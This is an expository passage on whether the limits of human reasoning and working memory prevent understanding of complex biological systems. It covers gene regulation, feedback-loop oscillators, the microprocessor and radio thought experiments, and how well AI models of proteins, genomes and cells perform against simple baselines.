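The exact limit depends on whether the outcome counts as a separate variable. In 1998 Halford and colleagues put the limit at about four variables including the outcome, which would allow three-way interactions. An earlier survey gave similar results. Of 30 staff and graduate students with experience of interactions, 10 said the most complex interaction they could confidently interpret was two-way, 14 said three-way and 6 said four-way. In the 2005 experiment, a four-way interaction counted as four variables, probably because a phrase like "prefer fresh cakes" merges the outcome with the first variable. Halford and colleagues call the limit soft, and "three or four" is a fair summary.

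### Chunks and what they hide

Experts think about far more than four things, which is the main objection to any such limit. Halford explains this by chunking, which means treating several variables as one. Speed relates three variables, since it equals distance divided by time, but a driver reads it off a dial as a single number. A physicist can then define acceleration as a change in speed over time, treat that as a single number too, and multiply it by mass to get force. Each step relates at most four variables, even though the final concept depends on many more.

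The drawback of chunking is that it hides the relations between the variables in a chunk. A driver can't tell from the dial what happens to speed if the distance grows and the time shrinks, and has to split speed into distance and time again to work that out. In the drug example, a doctor could call young women and older men "responders", which would reduce the three-way interaction to the simple rule that the drug works better for responders. But a colleague who knew only the label could not predict how the drug's effect changes as a woman grows older.

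The psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone objected that chunking gave the theory a loophole, because its proponents could count failure with five variables as confirmation and explain success as chunking. In their reply, *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, Halford's group answered that researchers must establish how people perform a task before counting its variables, and that people cannot process variables separately when they interact. They added that they had predicted the difficulty of several tasks before anyone observed it.

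The reply keeps the theory from being circular but makes it less useful for premise 3. The number of parts in a system doesn't by itself determine how difficult the system is to understand, because difficulty also depends on which chunks people have learned. Halford's group accepted that these chunks vary with expertise. A good chunk hides only relations that don't matter for the question at hand, and whether biologists can find such chunks for a living cell depends on the cell as much as on the biologists.

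People who have no suitable chunk and cannot divide the task can solve an easier problem instead. Halford and colleagues compare this to a researcher who collects data on three factors and then analyses them two at a time. Most of the conclusions will be correct, but the researcher will miss the three-way interaction. Halford told the University of Queensland that workers under time pressure may do the same and make wrong decisions. The doctor who concludes that the drug adds 20 points for everyone has simplified the problem in this way, and may still feel that the data are clear.

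### The link to working memory

Three or four is also a familiar number in research on working memory, the small store that keeps information available while a person uses it. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, revised George Miller's famous estimate of about seven items down to about four. In a typical test, coloured squares flash up and then reappear after a pause, and the participant says whether one of them has changed colour. If people remember $k$ of the $N$ squares and guess about the rest, then

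$$k=N\,(h+c-1)$$

where $h$ is the share of changes they notice and $c$ is the share of unchanged squares they correctly call unchanged. Someone who scores 75% on both with eight squares has a capacity of $8\times 0.5=4$.

Pascual-Leone's school disputes the figure of four and puts it nearer seven, partly because it also counts the mental procedures a person must keep active. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) ran five experiments on tasks from the two camps. The task used by Pascual-Leone's school gave an estimate just one unit higher than the squares task did when the squares appeared only briefly. Morra and colleagues suggest that both tasks draw on the same capacity and that the procedure itself takes up one unit in the squares task.

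Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, proposed that memory and reasoning have related limits, memory on the number of items and reasoning on the number of relations between them. Some evidence suggests that memory, too, is limited by relations more than by items. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember lists of words and then tested them on one word from each list. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but mostly by giving another word from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one went.

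### One inflow and one outflow

People also fail at problems with very few variables. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) a graph with two lines. One showed how many people entered a department store each minute for half an hour, and the other showed how many left. The number in the store is a stock, and the two lines are its flows:

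$$S_t=S_{t-1}+I_t-O_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the number of people inside at minute $t$, $I_t$ is the number who enter, and $O_t$ is the number who leave. All the students had taken calculus, and about 95% could say when the most people entered and when the most left.

They did much worse when asked when the store was fullest. The answer was minute 13, where the lines crossed and people began leaving faster than they entered. Only 44% got this right, while 29% chose minute 8, when the store was filling fastest, and 17% thought the graph didn't contain the answer. Only 31% could say when the store was emptiest.

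Cronin and colleagues then tested possible explanations for the failure. Cutting the data from 30 minutes to 12 made no significant difference, and neither did replacing the graph with a table or with sentences. Students did no better when the question was about water in a bathtub. In one experiment, 32 students had to stay for an hour unless they got everything right sooner. On the first attempt, 16% correctly said when the store was fullest. The experimenter marked wrong answers after each attempt, and by the sixth, 81% had answered correctly.

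In the simplest version of the task, 10 people entered a store and 5 left every minute, starting from an empty store. Nearly half of 37 undergraduates got it wrong, and most of those wrote that the store held 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5 people instead of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. They assumed that the total follows the same pattern as the net flow into it. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, and they think it also misleads people about the climate. When they wrote, greenhouse gas emissions were about double the rate at which natural processes removed the gases. The amount in the air would therefore keep rising, even while emissions fell, until emissions matched the rate of removal.

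The wording of the problem may matter more than these experiments suggest. In *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*, most participants found the right answer when the researchers presented the problems verbally. Cronin and colleagues found no benefit from using sentences, but their sentences only listed the numbers minute by minute. Perhaps people understand accumulation better than their answers to the graph problems suggest, and need a description that brings it to mind.

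Either way, limited capacity is a poor explanation. The store has one stock and two flows, which is within Halford's limit, and the first question only requires noticing where two lines cross. None of the four obstacles fits well. The pattern is visible, the parts are few, the account is short, and a teacher can explain in one sentence that the stock rises whenever more comes in than goes out. Change over time is therefore a separate difficulty from the number of parts. A cell has thousands of parts, but it also has many quantities that build up, drain away and feed back on one another, so the number of parts may not be the reason people misjudge what a cell will do.

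### Pictures, words and paper

The limit appears to apply to whatever a person relates at one moment, whether or not it is pictured. Halford's participants looked at bar graphs, but Halford and colleagues apply the limit to reasoning about relations in any form. They explicitly exempt vision, which they regard as a specialised system with a higher capacity. The sentence about the boy, the girl and the man contains no picture, and Cowan's evidence for four items, as Morra and colleagues describe it, covers words, sounds and images. Premise 2 therefore doesn't depend on premise 1, and there is no obvious reason why people with aphantasia should escape the limit.

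A limit of this kind is also easier to get around, because people don't have to relate everything at one moment. Halford's group illustrates this with a puzzle: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Most people find it maddening. But if Sunday is day 1 and tomorrow is day $x$, the puzzle becomes

$$x+5-2-1=6$$

and so $x=4$, which is Wednesday. The algebra contains the same relations as the words, but a person can deal with them one at a time.

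The same approach works on a five-way interaction, where Halford's participants could only guess. A person can write down the 32 numbers and subtract them in pairs to get 16 differences, then repeat the process to get 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. That takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers and their result. With 20 yes-or-no variables there are 1,048,576 combinations, which are too many to work through on paper but easy for a computer to handle.

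However, Halford and colleagues point out that somebody has to devise the procedure, and planning it requires understanding how the whole problem fits together. Others can then follow the steps without that understanding. A second limitation is that the procedure ends in a single number, which a person may calculate correctly without understanding the problem any better. Statisticians can compute interactions of any order, but four-way and higher interactions are "usually very difficult to interpret", according to the lesson *Interaction (8 of 8)*.

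The same lesson adds that such interactions are "rarely meaningful". If that holds beyond the data statisticians usually handle, people could understand a system with thousands of parts by studying a few variables at a time. A cell would exceed Halford's limit only if many of its parts depend on one another jointly and biologists cannot group them into chunks that leave out only unimportant details.

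## Gene regulation and signalling in the cell

Gene regulation is the standard example for premise 3 because its parts plainly don't work separately.

### Genes, enhancers and folded DNA

A gene is a stretch of DNA that contains the instructions for making a protein. To use it, a cell copies the gene into a molecule called messenger RNA and then builds the protein from the copy. Humans have about 20,000 genes. Muscle and skin cells have the same genes but use different ones. Genes make up barely 2% of the genome, according to Quanta Magazine, and at least some of the rest helps to regulate them.

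Copying starts when proteins called transcription factors attach to the DNA. In bacteria, a factor often fits one particular site, and a single signal turns a gene on or off. Human transcription factors attach less selectively and tend to work in pairs or groups. The same factor can switch a gene on in one type of cell and off in another, depending on which other factors are present. Statisticians would call this an interaction, as with the drug whose benefit depended on both age and sex.

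Transcription factors bind to enhancers, of which the human genome has hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions. One enhancer may influence several genes, and it may sit millions of DNA letters away from a gene it controls, with other genes in between. A protein motor called cohesin pulls the DNA into loops that bring the two together. The loops keep changing, so even two skin cells never have quite the same arrangement. Tightly packed DNA is hard for the factors to reach, which usually silences the genes in it. After a cell copies a gene, small RNA molecules can block the copy, or the cell can splice it into a different version. The cell makes all these regulators from genes in its own genome, and those genes are regulated in the same kind of way.

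The possible combinations multiply quickly. The number of ways to choose two or three genes from 20,000 is

$$\binom{20{,}000}{2}\approx 200\ \text{million},\qquad \binom{20{,}000}{3}\approx 1.3\ \text{trillion}$$

A biologist who examined one set of three every second, without sleeping, would need about 42,000 years. Enhancers would add far more.

These figures are counts of the combinations that could matter, and most of them probably don't. They show that nobody can find the important combinations by checking every one, which is a weaker claim than premise 3. Some of the difficulty is also missing data, which a better mind would lack too. The genome biologist Wendy Bickmore told Quanta it was "embarrassing" that, 25 years after the Human Genome Project, biologists still don't know where all the enhancers are or which genes they control.

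### Running a diagram in the mind

Biologists mostly explain such things with diagrams. In *Explanation in two dimensions*, the philosopher Laura Perini (2005) asks why, given that anyone could translate a diagram into sentences. Perini compares two diagrams of an enzyme that makes ATP, the cell's fuel. One shows its three subunits taking turns to be loose, tight and open, so that they pick up the raw materials, join them and release the ATP. This diagram is useful, but a reader can follow the same account in words. The other shows the enzyme's shape, which researchers also have as a long list of atomic coordinates. Nobody can work out the shape by reading the list, so the diagram is essential. This gives premise 1 some support, at least for shapes.

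The reader of a diagram of a mechanism also has to imagine the mechanism in motion. In *Diagrammatic Reasoning*, Bechtel goes through a diagram of the clock that gives mammalian cells their daily rhythm. The genes *Per* and *Cry* produce proteins that pair up, enter the cell's nucleus and block the molecules that switch the two genes on. Production stops, the proteins break down, the block lifts and production resumes.

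People can only imagine a mechanism like this working one piece at a time. Bechtel describes experiments in which the psychologist Mary Hegarty asked people how parts of a pulley system would move when someone pulled the rope. People took longer and made more mistakes when they had to imagine more operations to reach the answer. Their eyes moved along the chain from part to part, and they did worse when they had to reason backwards. This fits the limit of about four variables, since someone who handles one pulley at a time never has to relate them all at once.

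People commonly do better in two ways. One is to draw the image. In another experiment that Bechtel describes, people briefly saw a drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, and had time to see only one. None could find the other animal by inspecting their mental image, but all found it once they had drawn the image. The other way is to replace the imagined movement with a rule. People who had to say which way the last gear in a row would turn began by following each gear with their hands. They gestured less as they learned that with an odd number of gears, the first and last turn the same way.

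According to *Roles of Diagrams in Computational Modeling of Mechanisms* (Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2013), for most of the twentieth century biologists proposed simple sequences of operations and sometimes checked them by mental simulation. By the century's last decades, they knew of many mechanisms whose parts affect one another continuously and nonlinearly, and they could no longer track these mechanisms in their heads.

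Most feedback loops settle down, but anyone who runs the clock diagram mentally will conclude that the protein level rises and falls for ever. When a shower responds slowly to the tap, for example, a person who makes small corrections soon gets a steady temperature, while an impatient person keeps making the water too hot and then too cold. A drawing of the person, the tap and the water looks the same in both cases.

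### A loop of three substances

In the 1960s the biologist Brian Goodwin wrote equations for a gene that represses itself through two intermediates. Let $x$ be the amount of messenger RNA, $y$ the amount of the protein built from it, and $z$ the amount of a repressor that the protein helps to make. With all the other constants set to 1, the rates of change are

$$x'=\frac{k}{1+z^n}-x,\qquad y'=x-y,\qquad z'=y-z$$

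The subtracted terms describe breakdown. $k$ is the gene's maximum rate of production, and $n$ measures how steeply production falls as the repressor increases. When repressor is already plentiful, doubling it cuts production to about a half if $n=1$, but to about a sixteenth if $n=4$.

At a steady state nothing changes, so $x=y=z$ and $z(1+z^n)=k$. Every choice of $k$ and $n$ has exactly one such state. What matters is whether the levels return to it after a small disturbance, and that depends on how sensitive production is to the repressor there. A 1% rise in $z$ lowers production by about $G$%, where

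$$G=\frac{n\,z^n}{1+z^n}$$

Suppose the levels are rising and falling in a small wave around the steady state. Each of the three substances takes time to build up and break down, so it delays the wave and reduces its height. The repression turns the wave upside down, which is equivalent to delaying it by half a cycle. For the wave to return round the loop in step with itself, the three substances must delay it by another half cycle in total, or a sixth of a cycle each. A substance that delays a wave by a sixth of a cycle also halves its height. The three together therefore reduce the height to an eighth, and the repression multiplies it by $G$. The wave grows if $G$ is above 8 and dies away if it is below 8.

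The usual derivation reaches the same number by assuming that a disturbance changes in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$. Substituting this into the equations gives

$$(\lambda+1)^3=-G$$

The solutions with the largest real part have a real part of $\tfrac12\sqrt[3]{G}-1$. The disturbance grows when this is positive, which again means $G>8$.

Since $z^n/(1+z^n)$ is always less than 1, $G$ is always less than $n$. With $n=4$ the loop therefore cannot reach the threshold, however active the gene is. With $n=10$ it can, but only if $z^{10}$ exceeds 4, which requires $k$ to be more than about 5.7. Here are four loops with the same diagram:

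| $n$ | $k$ | Steady level | $G$ | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.0 | settles |
| 4 | 10 | 1.53 | 3.4 | settles |
| 10 | 2 | 1.00 | 5.0 | settles |
| 10 | 10 | 1.22 | 8.8 | oscillates |

Making the gene five times as active starts an oscillation only if the repressor acts abruptly enough. The system has only three substances, which is within Halford's limit, but the picture still leaves out what determines its behaviour.

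The threshold applies beyond this example. Taghvafard, Proskurnikov and Cao (2016) used such loops to model hormones in *Local and global analysis of endocrine regulation as a non-cyclic feedback system*, and proved that if $G$ stays below 8, no choice of the other constants makes the steady state unstable. This result covers only small disturbances. When they wrote, it still seemed to be an open problem whether a large disturbance could start a lasting oscillation below the threshold. For unstable loops, Katz, Giordano and Margaliot (2024), in *Convergence to periodic orbits in 3-dimensional strongly 2-cooperative systems*, identified a large set of starting points from which the levels always settle into a repeating cycle.

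Bechtel and Abrahamsen recount that Goodwin ran the equations on an analog computer and concluded that the loop would oscillate with $n$ equal to 2 or 3. In 1968 J. S. Griffith showed that this was wrong and that $n$ had to be larger than 8. This seemed to rule out the idea, because the usual explanation for an abrupt response is that several repressor molecules bind together, and *The Goodwin Model* (Gonze and Abou-Jaoudé, 2013) reports that this rarely gives an $n$ above 3 or 4. Griffith concluded that a single gene repressing itself could never keep oscillating in practice.

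The algebra also suggests where to look for a way out. If the loop has $m$ substances with equal breakdown rates, each has to delay the wave by only $1/m$ of half a cycle. The condition, which *Biological rhythms generated by a single activator-repressor loop with heterogeneity and diffusion* (2023) gives in general form, becomes

$$n>\sec^m\!\left(\frac{\pi}{m}\right)$$

The right-hand side is 8 for three substances, 4 for four and about 2.4 for six. A longer chain can oscillate with a much gentler repressor because it provides the same delay while weakening the oscillation less.

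Gonze and Abou-Jaoudé looked for a realistic source of abruptness instead. Cells often switch proteins on or off by attaching phosphate groups to them, and many signals travel through the cell this way. In their simulations, the repressor attached phosphates to a second protein, which kept the gene active until all the protein's phosphate sites were full. With ten sites, the loop oscillated much as Goodwin's equations predict. When they slowed the phosphate reactions 10,000-fold, the oscillations stopped. They also had to assume that one of these reactions was much faster than the rest, and found no experimental evidence for this. Their model shows only that a cell could produce a large $n$ this way.

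So the understanding came from algebra, in a form that a person can remember. "Three halvings make an eighth" explains the number 8, which nobody could find by looking at the loop. Diagrams still helped, because Goodwin labelled every arrow in his with a rate, and each equation combines the rates on the arrows that touch one substance.

### Clocks with sixteen equations

Real clocks have more parts. In fruit flies, PER protein peaks some hours after its messenger RNA, which led researchers in 1990 to propose a feedback loop like Goodwin's. In 1995 Albert Goldbeter showed that such a loop could keep oscillating with realistic constants once he added further nonlinear terms for protein breakdown. Biologists then found a second loop in mammals, involving the protein BMAL1, and Goldbeter and Jean-Christophe Leloup needed 16 equations to include it.

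Nobody can solve 16 such equations in their head or reduce them to one threshold, but Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe how researchers learned from them by experimenting on the model. When Leloup and Goldbeter set the production of PER to zero, the oscillation stopped. When they increased the production of BMAL1 with PER still at zero, the oscillation returned with a period of about 19 hours. By changing one constant, they also reproduced an inherited condition in which people fall asleep at around 7 p.m. and wake at 3 a.m. A later team with a more complete model held each of two groups of parts constant in turn, and concluded that the loops involving BMAL1 were the crucial ones.

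This explains how the clock works, though with gaps. It treats each loop as a chunk and identifies which chunk the rhythm depends on, while the computer handles everything inside. A person who relies on it also has to trust that the model includes the right parts, and a model can easily miss some. In 2008 Jesse Stricker and colleagues used equations to help design a genetic oscillator, which they put into *E. coli* bacteria. The equations predicted oscillation only for a narrow range of conditions, but the bacteria oscillated under almost every condition the team tried. The team then added steps that it had left out as unimportant, such as the folding of new proteins. The revised model matched the bacteria closely, and the team attributed the oscillation to the delays from the extra steps, as the formula for longer chains would suggest.

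The general lesson about feedback is also easy to teach. *Teaching Dynamics to Biology Undergraduates* (2022) describes a course at the University of California, Los Angeles, that spends two weeks on biological oscillation. Students use models to learn that steep negative feedback and delay are the key causes of oscillation, and then recognise the pattern in very different systems. The teachers report that students compare insulin and glucose to sharks and tuna, with remarks like "it's like the insulin eats the glucose".

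### The radio

Two decades earlier, the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik had asked for this kind of training in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). Research on apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, was producing about 10,000 papers a year, and he worried that the more facts biologists learned, the less they seemed to understand. To find out whether the difficulty came from the cell or from biologists' methods, he imagined them applying those methods to a broken transistor radio, a device people already understand. The radio had about a hundred components, which Lazebnik notes is comparable to the number in a fairly complex signalling pathway, a chain of molecules that relays a message through a cell.

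Lazebnik's biologists buy many working radios and sort the components by shape and colour. They remove components one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios, and see which radios stop playing. A lucky researcher finds a wire the radio can't play without, then the aerial it leads to, which becomes the Most Important Component. A rival finds a different part that some radios need instead, and the two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which part is needed. The biologists end up with a catalogue of every part and connection. They can use it to replace a part that has visibly burned out, but not to fix a radio with several parts out of tune, because tuning doesn't show in a component's appearance or connections.

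Lazebnik argues that an engineer could fix a broken radio where a biologist would fail, because engineers have a formal language. A circuit diagram follows fixed rules, so every engineer reads it the same way and can pick out a familiar unit such as an amplifier. It also gives quantities. Biologists instead draw a favourite protein in the middle, connect it to everything else with arrows, and write that a "balance" between certain proteins "appears to control" whether a cell lives. Lazebnik accepts that people can track only so many variables, but he thinks a formal language compensates for this, and that a system seems complex largely because people don't yet understand it.

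The four loops in the table support Lazebnik's point about tuning. They have identical parts and connections and differ only in $k$ and $n$, so a biologist with a perfect wiring diagram of all four couldn't tell which one oscillates. If he is right, what looks like a limit of the mind is partly a fault in biologists' notation, which people can correct.

The repair is a thought experiment, though, and it favours the engineer because other engineers designed the radio, using standard parts and a plan they could follow. A formal language also doesn't supply the diagram. Lazebnik admits in a caption that he had lost the diagram of his own radio, which partly explained why it was still broken.

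### The microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, turned Lazebnik's joke into an experiment. They used the 3,510-transistor processor from the Apple I computer and the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out every connection, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it perfectly and record the state of every transistor at every moment. They then applied standard methods from neuroscience while the simulated chip started up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

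First they disabled one transistor at a time. In 1,565 cases it made no difference, and in 1,560 none of the games would start. The remaining 385 transistors stopped only one or two games. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, and a game fails if it needs an operation that has been disabled. A researcher who saw only which games failed might wrongly conclude that one of the transistors was specific to *Donkey Kong*.

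The other methods were about as misleading. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, though none of the five examined had a direct role in setting it. Regions of the chip showed brain-like rhythms, but these were by-products of the computation. A method for detecting which regions influence which got some connections right but missed an obvious one. Another method, which compresses the activity of all the transistors into a few patterns, picked up the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but revealed little about how the chip processes information.

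Electrical engineering students learn how a processor works in an ordinary course. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, often by combining numbers held in small stores called registers. The adding unit consists of smaller adders, which consist of logic gates made of a few transistors each. At every level, a person deals with a handful of parts and can ignore what is inside them. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy, although the researchers had complete data and could run any experiment.

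The chip is relevant to premise 3 because people understand it very well, even though it has thousands of interacting parts. It shows that a failure to understand such a system may come from the methods, and that more data won't necessarily help. It can't show that a cell has a similar hierarchy, because a small team designed the chip over a few years and nobody designed the cell. Jonas and Kording also point out that they only watched games starting up, and that disabling transistors would have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat one simple operation. A fair summary is that these methods, used in the ordinary way, would have failed even if the system was understandable.

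### Limits on mechanistic explanation

Some biologists think no notation will be enough. Víctor de Lorenzo (2024), in *The principle of uncertainty in biology*, argues that mechanistic understanding may be unreachable beyond a certain level of complexity, even in theory. He gives three reasons. Living things grow, mutate and evolve, so the cell a biologist measures has changed slightly a moment later. Their parts also have properties that depend on context. For example, a promoter, the stretch of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, responds differently if someone moves it elsewhere in the genome or grows the cells on different food. Finally, biological material is soft and changes shape, which makes accurate prediction even harder.

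The point about context is the best answer to Lazebnik. Engineers can use a formal language because a resistor behaves much the same in any radio, so its value on the diagram stays accurate. If a promoter's value changes with its surroundings, and the possible surroundings are endless, nobody can complete such a diagram for gene regulation.

But an explanation doesn't always need the number. The loop calculation covers every value of $k$ and $n$, so a biologist can use it to predict what happens if a change of food raises $k$ from 2 to 10. Context then becomes one more variable in the equations. This works as long as only a few features of the context matter. If dozens matter, and the effect of each depends on the others, the equations will soon be as hard to understand as the cell.

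De Lorenzo also treats mechanistic understanding and complete predictability as inseparable. He contrasts biology with the prediction of eclipses and compares biologists to physicists, who had to give up on exact positions for very small particles. Yet those physicists still had a theory, and meteorologists can explain how a thunderstorm forms without knowing which village it will hit. His first and third reasons mostly show that biologists can't predict exactly what an individual cell will do, but they might still be able to explain how cells of that kind work.

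De Lorenzo's most difficult example is the community of microbes in the human gut. Its many species swap genes with one another and molecules with their host, and it varies with a person's age, diet and location. He thinks mechanistic studies of this community are virtually impossible, and he would settle for AI systems that find useful patterns without explaining them, as AlphaFold does for protein shapes. This is reasonable practical advice but weaker evidence of a permanent limit, because he doesn't say how much complexity is too much or how anyone could tell. He also gives examples of success on a smaller scale, such as artificial gene circuits whose behaviour biologists can predict very accurately.

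Bickmore, who wasn't answering de Lorenzo, is more hopeful about the genome. "We've got a handle on it now," she told Quanta. Her tentative explanation of why human DNA needs its complicated folding gives an idea of what she means, because it has very few parts and anyone can follow it. She suspects that animals with more types of tissue needed finer control over their genes, and therefore more enhancers, but that there wasn't room for all of them beside the genes. They ended up further away, and the DNA had to loop and fold to bring them back into contact.

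It also leaves out nearly everything a doctor would want to know about a particular patient, such as which enhancer a mutation has damaged and how that affects a particular type of cell. Bickmore expects AI models of the genome to be useful for such questions but limited, largely because nobody has yet collected the data on how all the body's cell types change during development.

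## AI models of proteins, genomes and cells

Bickmore's main worry about AI is missing data, and the results so far support it. Biologists have plenty of good data on protein shapes, and AI predicts many of these shapes nearly as accurately as laboratories can measure them. It also predicts the effects of many DNA mutations. But until late 2026 it was hardly better than a simple average at predicting what happens in a cell when someone switches off a gene.

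### From a chain to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds. A typical chain has a few hundred of them and folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the position of every atom from the order of the amino acids and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. In a blind contest in 2020, its typical error was about the width of an atom.

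Much of the information comes from evolution. AlphaFold first searches databases for related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines up their sequences. Suppose positions 12 and 47 touch in the folded protein and hold together because one has a positive charge and the other a negative charge. A mutation that reverses the charge at 12 weakens the protein, unless another mutation also reverses the charge at 47. The two positions therefore tend to change together. If half of the sequences have a positive charge at 12, half have a negative charge at 47, and the positions are unrelated, about a quarter should have both:

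$$0.5\times 0.5=0.25$$

If the real share is 0.45, the two positions probably touch. Enough pairs like this determine the protein's shape, much as a table of distances between towns lets you draw a map. AlphaFold's network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions and revises the entries in groups of three. For example, if position 12 is close to position 47 and 47 is close to 80, 12 can't be far from 80.

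Biologists knew the evolutionary principle long before AlphaFold and had used it to predict which positions in a protein touch, so it is not a concept that only machines have. But nobody can follow how the trained network weighs thousands of weak correlations against one another, which seems to be a limit of human capacity.

AlphaFold also leaves out how the chain reaches its shape. The biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in the 1960s that a chain can't simply try every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, there would be

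$$3^{100}\approx 5\times 10^{47}$$

shapes, and a chain that tried ten trillion of them a second would need about $10^{27}$ years. Many real proteins fold in less than a second, so something must guide them. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022), Carlos Outeiral and colleagues tested whether programs that predict shapes pick up the route as well. The programs' intermediate steps were a worse guide to how a protein folds than the mere length of its chain.

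A single mutation can stop a protein from folding properly, but AlphaFold often predicts nearly the same shape with or without the mutation, because one changed amino acid hardly alters the evolutionary evidence the model uses. A biologist who understood the folding process would have a better chance of spotting the problem.

### From DNA to gene activity

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, learns to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model learns to predict text. Its predecessor, Evo, learned from 2.7 million genomes of bacteria, similar single-celled organisms and their viruses, according to Chemistry World. Evo 2's training data added the genomes of plants, animals and people, for a total of about 9 trillion letters.

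A model like this assigns a probability to any stretch of DNA, so researchers can use it to judge a mutation:

$$\text{score}=\log P(\text{mutated DNA})-\log P(\text{original DNA})$$

A very negative score means the mutated version looks unlike what evolution tends to preserve, which suggests the mutation is harmful. Some mutations in the gene *BRCA1* greatly increase the risk of breast cancer, and Evo 2 distinguished these from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. The Evo models can also write DNA. In 2025 researchers used them to design complete genomes for a small virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of roughly 300 designs produced working viruses.

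AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, can help show what a mutation disrupts, which researchers can't infer from a low probability alone. It takes in up to a million letters of DNA and predicts the results of laboratory measurements in many types of cell, including how active each gene is, how the cell splices the RNA copies of genes and how tightly the DNA is packed. To judge a mutation, researchers compare the predictions with and without it. AlphaGenome matched or beat the best specialised models on nearly all of its 26 tests of predicting mutations' effects.

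In one success, AlphaGenome predicted that leukaemia mutations near the gene *TAL1*, but not inside it, would switch the gene on by creating a binding site for a particular transcription factor. Biologists had already found this mechanism by experiment. The example still matters for premise 5, because the model's outputs included the intermediate steps, so nobody had to look inside the network to get an explanation.

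Both models start from the DNA sequence, but the science writer Philip Ball argued in Quanta Magazine that the sequence may not contain enough information. How a cell uses its DNA depends partly on chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging. Diet, environment and gut microbes also affect the genome's state. The biologist Adrian Woolfson, whom Ball cites, therefore thinks models of the genome won't be able to predict every consequence of a mutation.

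AlphaGenome gets round part of this by learning separate predictions for each cell type in its training data, but it can't do so for cell types outside that data. Technology Networks' *AI Predicts Genome Activity Across Different Cell Types* describes another partial solution, a model called Corgi from the Max Planck Institute for Molecular Genetics. Corgi takes in the activity of a large set of regulatory genes along with the DNA, so it can make different predictions for the same sequence in different cells. Ball's objection is sound for models given only DNA, but the limitation comes from their input, and a person who had only the sequence would face it too.

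### Virtual cells and simple baselines

Models of whole cells usually represent a cell as a list of up to about 20,000 numbers, each measuring one gene's activity by the amount of messenger RNA it produces. To see how genes affect one another, researchers use CRISPR to turn one gene up or down in many cells and then measure all the others. The aim is a "virtual cell" that predicts how any type of cell will respond to any change. Infobae's *Qué son las células virtuales y por qué generan optimismo* (2026) describes an early attempt, Geneformer, which was trained on about 30 million cells.

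In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven AI models against deliberately crude methods. Five of the models, including Geneformer, were foundation models, large networks that learn from broad data before researchers adapt them to particular tasks. The first test used data from leukaemia cells in which an earlier team had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 genes pairs. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other pairs.

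The crudest baseline assumed that nothing would change. Another simply added the effects of the two genes:

$$\hat y_{AB}=y_A+y_B-y_0$$

Here $y$ is the logarithm of a third gene's activity after researchers turn up gene A or gene B, and $y_0$ is its value in untouched cells. The baseline needs no data on pairs of genes. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original values, so if A alone doubles the third gene's activity and B alone triples it, the baseline predicts that both together will increase it sixfold.

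Every AI model had a substantially larger error than this additive baseline. The baseline can't predict interactions, so the researchers also tested whether the models could identify gene pairs with a surprising joint effect, such as a tenfold increase where addition predicts sixfold. None did better than assuming no change. For most measured genes, three of the models gave the same prediction whichever genes the experimenters had made more active.

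These results also bear on premise 3. Of 124,000 joint effects (124 pairs, each with 1,000 measured genes), only 5,035, or about 4%, differed detectably from the sum of the separate effects. So a person with a calculator could predict much of what two genes do together in these cells. The low count partly reflects the use of logarithms, because a doubling combined with a tripling is additive on a log scale but counts as an interaction on an ordinary one. The data also cover only pairs in one line of cancer cells, and noise may have hidden small interactions. Larger groups of genes could still interact in ways that don't appear in pairs.

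The second test covered single genes that the models had never seen anyone switch off. This time the baselines were the average of all the responses in the training data and a linear model:

$$Y\approx GWP^{T}+b$$

$G$ describes each measured gene with ten numbers, $P$ describes each switched-off gene with ten more, $W$ is a ten-by-ten table of weights that combines them, and $b$ is the average response. No AI model consistently beat either baseline. Only the linear model with $P$ taken from experiments on a different type of cell consistently beat every other method, which suggests that data on switched-off genes were more useful for prediction than data on millions of undisturbed cells.

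Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review their code, and acknowledged using only four datasets, all from cancer cells, which Geneformer's developers had deliberately left out of its training. But other groups found much the same. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at the drug company Pfizer, also beat the best deep learning methods with a simple baseline in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as three established models across ten datasets.

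Jessica Theodoris, who led the work on Geneformer, replies that such comparisons miss the most valuable use of these models, which is to suggest directions that no person has thought of. According to Infobae, Geneformer identified genes that might be worth targeting in heart disease, and experiments on heart cells supported the suggestion. This is a fair defence of the models as a source of hypotheses, since a model that is often wrong can still be useful if its good suggestions are easy to test. But its usefulness doesn't show that it represents a cell better than a biologist does.

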